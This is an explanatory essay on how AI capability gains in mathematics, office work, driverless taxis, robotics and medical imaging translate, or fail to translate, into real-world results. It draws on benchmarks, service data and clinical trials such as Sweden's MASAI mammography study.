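Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred new problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer, such as a very large number, that is hard to guess and can be checked by a program. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* that models reached 94% by September 2026.

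OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, so critics worried about data leakage. Open problems are a better test in this respect, because nobody has an answer that could leak.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was one of these. It states that if a set of polynomial formulas passes a certain simple test, another set of polynomials can always undo them. By July 2026 somebody using the AI model Fable had found formulas in three variables that pass the test but can't be undone. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Many problems in mathematics have answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

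Proofs are harder to mark than formulas, because mistakes can be hard to spot in a long argument. Mathematicians deal with this by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language, so that a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, but this takes far less work than checking the proof. The program can also mark a model's practice attempts, so models can now learn to prove theorems through reinforcement learning.

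Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked this way. On 4 December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 gives a better idea of how often a model fails than a list of famous successes does. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of those problems, or roughly 9%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI withdrew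 three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

A 9% success rate that would be unacceptable in an accountant is extraordinary in mathematics, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and a checker can discard many of the bad proofs before anyone relies on them.

### Scaling laws and the supply of text

Before reinforcement learning became so important, companies improved language models mostly by making them bigger and giving them more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the gains in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) with a formula, or scaling law:

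L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how many tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain even if the model and its training text were unlimited in size, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs.

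Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and estimated β at about 0.37. Multiplying the data by k then divides the data term, B/D^β, by k^0.37. Halving the term therefore requires 2^(1/0.37), or about 6.5, times as much data.

Hoffmann's team trained a model on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the refitted formula, its total error is about 1.98, of which a shortage of data accounts for only 0.075. Halving the data term would take about 9 trillion tokens and reduce the total error by 2%. Halving it three times would take nearly 390 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't predict which new abilities a small drop in error will bring, so it is a poor guide to when a field will change.

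In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public, human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, not enough for that third halving. They thought language models would most likely use it all by around 2028. The 2022 version of the study had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

That date has passed, and models have kept improving, partly because companies now have models write some of the training text. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot had a model rephrase factual passages to train Kimi K2. In a trial, training once on each of ten rephrased versions gave 29% accuracy on a factual quiz, compared with 24% from training on the original ten times.

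Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that synthetic text can also make models worse. If each generation of models trains only on the output of the last, rare facts and phrasings gradually disappear. Other researchers found that the decline largely stops if the synthetic text is added to the human text instead of replacing it.

Practice environments also let a model act and see the result. An engineer might build an imitation online shop, ask the model to return a pair of shoes, and have a program check whether the refund went through. One such shop can produce thousands of different exercises.

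Running out of training text looks much less serious for programming and mathematics than it did in 2024. Model-generated data helps less in medicine and materials science. For example, a model can write a million plausible patient histories without learning whether an untested drug works.

### Work without an answer key

A manager who reorganises a department may not know for a year whether it was a good idea, and can't rerun the year to see what would have happened without the change. A model therefore can't be trained on millions of attempts at this kind of work through reinforcement learning. METR pointed out in 2025 that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmarks mostly leave out their main skills.

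Even in programming, automatic tests don't measure all of the work. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of it ready to use. It typically lacked documentation or proper tests, or was untidy. In a larger METR study published in March 2026, the people who maintain such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The gap between passing tests and being ready to use seems to have narrowed, although the studies used different tasks.

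Some of METR's new tasks of November 2026 depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models that can do a week's programming to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The same models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This gap might close in two ways. Rein argues that if the methods that work for software are general, extending them to other fields may mostly take commercial effort. Companies already pay specialists to write marking schemes for reports and legal memos, then have a second model apply them. Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to other tasks.

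OpenAI's benchmark GDPval gives some support to the optimists. It covers 44 occupations, and its tasks, such as preparing a sales presentation or a care plan, take professionals about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 they judged the best model's work to be as good or better 48% of the time. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. The scores rose quickly even though no simple program can mark work such as a sales presentation.

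But each GDPval task gives the model a complete written brief and ends when the model hands over a document. A manager also has to notice that a presentation is needed, find out what the client cares about and deal with the reply. AI will therefore probably take over the writing and analysis in management much sooner than the decisions, for which there is still no good source of practice or grading.

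### From test scores to finished work

People who build benchmarks choose tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. METR therefore expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. The choice of field affects the results even more. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation that computers in the early 1990s would already have had time horizons of hours or days if measured on chess, but those computers could do very little of anyone's job.

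Even within office work, AI can look capable or incapable depending on which tasks are tested. In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animations, building plans and games. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. That result is now more than a year old, but the best GDPval score at the time was 48%, and both tests were presented as representing paid work.

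Missing context is another problem. METR gives people and AI the same self-contained instructions, so a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for a new employee, not for somebody who knows the project. In an example from Epoch AI, a language model can easily write a polite reply to a job offer, but it may not know whether the recipient wants the job or what the two people agreed over lunch. A better model won't help unless somebody records that information and lets the model see it.

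Reliability limits how much work people can hand over to AI agents. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate to those for lower success rates, so it would remain far shorter for years. The importance of reliability depends on how much harm an error does. A programmer can rerun a failed test, but money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

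AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on agents that help with AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares these figures with extrapolations of METR's chart. He puts the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 at 26.7 hours, at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

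The extrapolation relies on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it runs well past 16 hours, the point at which METR stopped trusting its own measurements. Critics also told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But even if these objections account for two-thirds of the same-model ratio at OpenAI, an agent that can reliably do a two-hour test task would manage only about 11 minutes of a researcher's ordinary work.

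## Driverless cars and robots: demonstrations, data and service records

An office agent's mistake usually stays on a screen until somebody acts on it, but a car or a robot acts at once. Machines that move therefore need to be much more reliable than most software. Suppose a job has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the mistakes are independent of one another:

| Success rate per step | Share of 100-step jobs completed |
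|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A robot that completes 37% of its jobs would be useless in a kitchen, but its makers could film a flawless video of it in fewer than three takes on average. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't yet do.

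Telling a reliable robot from an unreliable one takes many trials. If a machine makes no mistakes in n attempts, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot errs less than once in 10,000 steps therefore takes about 30,000 steps without a mistake, or 300 perfect jobs in a row if each job has 100 steps.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Human drivers in those cities have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 4.8 million miles, according to Waymo. A company's driverless cars would have to travel about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that they do better than human drivers.

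### From an empty motorway to paying passengers

In 1987 a van drove itself along more than 20 kilometres of empty German motorway at up to 96 kilometres an hour. Ernst Dickmanns and his group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had fitted it with cameras and computers that tracked the edges of the lane. In 1995 the group's next car travelled from Munich to Denmark in ordinary traffic, driving itself for about 95% of the distance. A person still had to drive about 80 of the trip's more than 1,600 kilometres.

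DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later ran three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 no vehicle finished a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best vehicle covered just over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six finished a 60-mile course on a closed air base while obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009.

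After such quick improvement, many people expected driverless cars within a few years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

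*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), charts 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives made in 2017 or earlier. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none came true. Brooks adds that the goal has since changed. "Self-driving car" used to mean a family car that could take its owner anywhere, and it now mostly means a taxi service within a mapped area.

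That more modest service arrived in 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, 33 years after Dickmanns's motorway drive. Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023, and Austin and Atlanta by 2025. Several competitors gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors suspended its Cruise taxis in 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and closed the business the next year.

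### Service in late 2026

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes the figure from California Public Utilities Commission data. September was a record month, but rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the quarter before.

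Waymo operated in 15 cities by September 2026, up from five at the end of 2025, although other counts for the same month give 13 or 14. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts its fleet at about 4,000 cars and its paid rides at over half a million a week. Outside estimates from August 2025, quoted by Brooks, add up to about 1,800 cars, so the fleet has roughly doubled in a little over a year. Waymo's plan to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would multiply the fleet by five in the next 14 months.

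Robotaxis still do a tiny share of all driving. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove just over four million miles a week, about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. There were about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). New York City alone licenses roughly 100,000 taxis and hire cars.

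In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Some driving without passengers is normal: the state's air regulator estimated that ride-hailing cars with human drivers drove 38.5% of their miles without a passenger in 2018. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, or was positioning them for new areas, but the data can't show which.

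### Are the cars safer than people?

A direct comparison of crash counts would be biased against driverless cars, because their operators have had to report even a scraped undercarriage to the federal government, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Researchers have dealt with this difference in reporting in three ways.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that injure someone or set off an airbag. The human figures come from police records of ordinary passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same cities, with extra weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark, or about 74% fewer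 without the correction for unreported crashes. They had about 3 crashes causing death or serious injury, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, read the federal crash reports one by one and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of these crashes involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers. The cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, according to the institute's paper *Rise of the machines*.

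A third group, including the insurer Swiss Re and researchers at Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The advantage was almost as large against recent cars with driver-assistance features, so comparing new cars with old ones does not fully explain it.

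The studies agree on the direction of the effect but less on its size. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS count includes many minor collisions, and because Waymo's sensors are expensive, a small bump is more likely to reach the reporting threshold. Waymo also gives busy districts extra weight, which raises the human crash rate it compares itself with. There is now strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers on city streets. However, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and 271 million miles are too few for a good comparison of deaths, because Americans die in traffic only about 1.3 times per 100 million miles.

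### Remote help

Driverless taxis still get help from people. When a Waymo car's software cannot confidently choose what to do, the car can send its camera images to a human agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The agents do not steer, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

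Outsiders long had to guess how often driverless cars need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked in 2026 refused to say. California's data now include a figure for Waymo of 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles. If that rate held everywhere, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour in February, and employing those agents costs far less than paying a driver for every car. But the rate did not improve between the second and third quarters, and Brooks expects it to determine whether the business makes money.

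The average workload of remote agents matters less than the peaks. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm, which creates a shared bottleneck that human drivers don't have. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

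Remote advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. Brooks argues that a car that relies on such help is not driverless in the sense that companies promised. This matters for forecasts because a service that needs people on call, and others to clean, charge and tow the cars, will spread more slowly than an app.

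### Why it took so long

Dickmanns's van could follow an empty motorway because almost nothing unusual happened on it. Much of the later work went into rare events. Each is uncommon, but new ones occur in a city every day. Brooks, for example, once stood in front of a Waymo car on a steep San Francisco street to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. The car backed up and tried again twice.

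Driverless cars still have trouble on freeways. Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in the summer of 2026. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways in November, and that Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Proving that the cars were safe took years because it required millions of miles of driving. Waymo's first large crash comparison, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to late 2023. After 14 years of work, the company had only half the mileage that the serious-injury test described above requires even with a perfect record. Its cumulative mileage is now almost forty times what it was then.

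Hardware and permits added further delays. A laser sensor of the kind used on early driverless cars cost about $75,000, and sensors also have to keep working in rain and dirt. Regulators grant permission area by area. In August, Waymo received approval to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

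Once the system worked in a few places, though, adding cities became much quicker. Waymo took five years to go from one metropolitan area to five, and less than a year to add about ten more. Extrapolating from the pace of 2020 to 2025 would have missed this acceleration. The new areas include Denver, where it often snows heavily, although Brooks had noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about snowy cities.

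Tesla has taken a different approach, relying mainly on cameras and on data from customers' cars. In July 2025 METR estimated that the distance Tesla's system drives between interventions doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons in software doubled every two to six months. Ten doublings, an increase of about 1,000 times, would take almost 17 years at Tesla's rate and just over three years at one doubling every four months.

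Ten doublings would take a car from one driver intervention every 300 miles to one every 300,000 miles or so, slightly further than human drivers in Waymo's cities go between injury crashes. This probably overstates how much improvement is still needed, since drivers often intervene when no crash would have followed. METR also calls its comparison across fields noisy. Still, having billions of miles of customers' driving to learn from was not enough to put Tesla ahead of Waymo. Tesla's Austin taxis carried a safety monitor through most of 2025, while Waymo had been running without one for years.

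### How robots learn to handle things

A car has three main controls (steering, power and brakes) and must avoid hitting things, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints, by Brooks's count, and has to handle objects in most useful jobs. Its makers can't program every movement in advance, so they mostly train it on examples.

The most direct way to collect training data for robots is teleoperation, in which a person moves a set of controls and the robot copies the motion, for instance to fold a shirt. A computer records the camera images and joint positions. A model then learns to predict the person's next movement from each moment of the recording. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, notes that these recordings fit the robot's body exactly, but that each one occupies both a robot and a person. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and many recordings prove useless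 for training.

Training robots in simulation is much cheaper than training them on real hardware. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, varying friction, weight and lighting so that real conditions fall within the range the robots have practised. This works well for walking, where only a few hard feet touch the ground, and less well for handling cloth or food, whose behaviour is difficult to calculate. In 2019 OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated practice to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The real hand then completed 60% of attempts at ordinary scrambles and 20% at the hardest ones.

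Companies also record people at work, sometimes with goggles and sensor gloves. These recordings are easier to collect than teleoperation data because they don't require a robot. But human hands differ from robot hands, and video alone does not show how hard a person is gripping an object.

Many recent systems combine such sources in a vision-language-action model. Engineers start with a model that can already recognise objects such as mugs because it has learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to produce movements. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, dividing each part of a movement into 256 levels and treating the levels like words. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from its robot training, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training.

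### How large is the data gap?

The roboticist Ken Goldberg describes a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A large language model may train on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need nearly 90,000 years to read them all.

Generalist AI, an American start-up, has one of the largest collections of robot data that a company has described. In November 2025 it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of people and machines handling objects. The text is around 3,000 times longer. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would need about 1,500 years to match the text. If its collection doubled every year, it would need fewer than 12.

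Hours are an arbitrary unit, though. If two arms with seven joints each record their joint positions 50 times a second, 270,000 hours contain about 680 billion numbers, and the gap shrinks from 3,000-fold to about 22-fold. The smaller figure understates the gap, because a joint's position barely changes in a fiftieth of a second. The comparison shows that robot data is scarce, but it doesn't measure how much data robots need.

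How the data is collected is a more stubborn problem. People wrote the web for their own reasons, and drivers produce driving data on their way to work. But eight hours of paid teleoperation yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell for narrow jobs, then collecting data while they work.

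### Tests in unfamiliar places

A home robot has to work in kitchens its makers have never seen, so the most informative tests are in places new to the robot. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran more than 15,000 such trials for a 2025 study. They found that a robot's performance in new places improved steadily with the number of different places and objects in its training, while repeating demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time, in new places with new objects, at each of two tasks, one of them pouring water.

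Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, tested robots on longer chores in 2025. It trained a model called π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robots then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though they still made frequent mistakes. The model did almost as well as one that had trained in the test home.

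Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories it had not seen before, it picked up and placed new objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. Long chores were much harder. In Stanford's 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, teams trained simulated robots on 10,000 demonstrations of 50 household activities, and the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work.

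The results for short and long tasks are consistent if errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at 90% of short tasks completes ten in a row only 35% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes and tries again. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that their robots could open drawers and pick up bags in new homes with 74% success, which rose to 90% when a language model checked the result and triggered another attempt. Retrying can't fix some errors, such as dropping and breaking a glass.

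Public contests make it harder to hide failures. Newman found both impressive feats and "a lot of spectacular failures" in videos from the recent World Humanoid Robot Games. As of September 2026, he knew of no general-purpose robot that the public could try the way people can try ChatGPT.

### Will more data be enough?

Robot-learning companies argue that their field is where language models were a few years ago. Generalist reports that its models' prediction errors fall smoothly as training data grows, much like the scaling laws for text. The experiments at Tsinghua and Physical Intelligence support the claim that variety in the training data helps. Investors seem persuaded. They have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups so far in 2026, more than twice the previous full-year record.

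Robots can improve predictably with more data and still improve slowly. If a robot's failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of its training data, cutting failures from 10% to 0.1% would take 10,000 times as much data. The companies therefore have a stronger case that they can build robots that attempt almost any task than that they can build robots that work unsupervised. Letting robots practise and learn from their own failures may improve reliability faster than having them copy people. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that this at least halved failure rates on some difficult tasks.

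Brooks believes the companies are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and people rely on them constantly. In one experiment, a researcher numbed a woman's fingertips, and she took about four times as long to light a match, although she could see perfectly well. Most robot training data includes little or no information about touch. Newman adds that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

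Sight can replace touch in some delicate work. For two decades, surgeons sewed up patients with teleoperated robots that gave them almost no sense of touch, and they learned to judge tension by watching the tissue. But surgeons have a lifetime of experience handling things, which a robot that learns from cameras lacks.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the main problem is the learning method. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as a large language model's training text. A teenager can then learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun concludes that machines need to learn how the world responds to actions, and V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta built, was a step in that direction. Its results suggest that ordinary video can replace a lot of robot data. If that holds up, it would also help the companies he criticises.

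Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, thinks a robot's body matters as much as its software. A springy leg absorbs some of a shock before any computer can react. A stiff leg passes all of it on, even if it is precisely controlled, so more recordings can't make up for a badly designed leg.

Both sides have money at stake, since the optimists sell humanoids and Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. Brooks has at least made a testable prediction, that robots in regular use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. Robots' limited sense of touch and the difficulty of making durable hands look like real obstacles to cooking, repairs and personal care, but they matter much less for moving boxes.

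### Robots at work

Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat set movements on parts that arrive in a known position. Amazon passed one million warehouse robots in 2025, and most of them carry shelves or packages along floors that the company laid out for them. In both cases, engineers avoided the hardest problems by changing the surroundings to suit the machine.

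Robots that can pick up varied objects are newer. Amazon's Vulcan, which has force sensors in its grippers, could handle about 75% of the types of items in the company's warehouses when Amazon presented it in 2025, and people deal with the rest. A warehouse can benefit from a robot like this long before the robot can do the whole job, whereas a household with one robot has nobody standing by to take over.

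Other robots avoid touching things. Dexory's machines roll through warehouses and scan racks up to 60 feet high to record where every pallet is. Andrei Danescu, who runs the company, told Lichtenberg that a demonstration is easy to put together, and that the test is whether a robot has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two.

Humanoids had not come close to that by the end of 2025. Agility's Digit had moved over 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia in about 17 months, or roughly 200 a day. A worker moving one container a minute would handle 480 in an eight-hour shift. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, a robot from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over some 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. These were real jobs, but each was a single repetitive task. For comparison, one of Brooks's older robots, a one-armed, legless Sawyer, ran for 35,236 hours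 in an Oregon factory.

Legs also create a safety problem that better training data won't solve. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, and a humanoid that loses power while balancing may fall on whoever pressed it. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed. Agility has kept its Digit robot apart from human workers, which is possible in a warehouse but not in a home.

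## Medicine and drug development: evidence from clinical trials

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's prediction

Reading medical scans looks much easier to automate than handling boxes. The images are already digital, and hospitals hold millions of old ones with doctors' reports. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though a fuller quotation in The New Republic shows he added that it might take ten.

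The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

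The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depended on matters outside Hinton's expertise. The prediction has held up better, at least for single tasks. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

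The usual explanation for the growth is that radiologists do much more than read scans, but demand also grew. Reading takes up only 36% of radiologists' time, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would still need about a third fewer radiologists, so their other work can't fully explain the growth. Radiology caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

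The tools are also narrow. A program trained to find pneumonia may miss a broken rib in the same image, and models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used in a different hospital. Rules also limit how the tools are used. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI working alone missed a tumour.

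These obstacles could disappear at very different times. A government could change a payment rule within a year or two, and broader models may solve the problem of narrow tools. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, already believes that AI could replace a great many radiologists, a view that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. The employment figures can't resolve this disagreement, because they show only that the obstacles together have been enough so far to prevent widespread replacement.

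Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, though he still thinks he had the direction right, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so a hospital that followed his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have run out of new specialists just as the shortage grew.

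### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI can take over part of the work of reading mammograms, or breast X-rays, comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

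The reduction in reading work follows from the scoring. If a tenth of women get a score of 10, each woman's scans need an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction in the trial was 44%.

Radiologists working with the AI also found more cancers, but finding more at screening is not enough. Some cancers appear between screenings, often because they grow fast or were missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final count of these interval cancers. The detection figures below come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of trials of AI in diagnosis.

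| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse, meaning that it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its goal. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

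The table also shows that screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may grow so slowly that treating them does more harm than good. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, so nobody knows whether the benefits of finding these cancers outweigh the harms.

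### Why a trial can overturn a good score

A benchmark for Transpara could show how well the program ranks stored scans with known diagnoses, but not how radiologists behave when they see its scores. They might trust the scores too much, or waste time on false alarms. A randomised trial measures how the program and the radiologists perform together, on patients as they arrive. Because patients are assigned to the AI at random, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, which statisticians can allow for. IBM sold Watson for Oncology without this kind of evidence that it helped patients.

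American regulators approved an older kind of computer-aided detection for breast screening in 1998, after tests suggested that it helped radiologists notice cancers, and most clinics adopted it. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85% of cancers with it and 87% without it. The comparison was not randomised, but it showed no sign of the expected benefit.

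### Patients who ask a language model

The gap between model and user is even larger when the public asks language models for advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios about somebody falling ill. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model, and a fourth used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

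When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the group without the models, and chose the right course of action about as often as that group.

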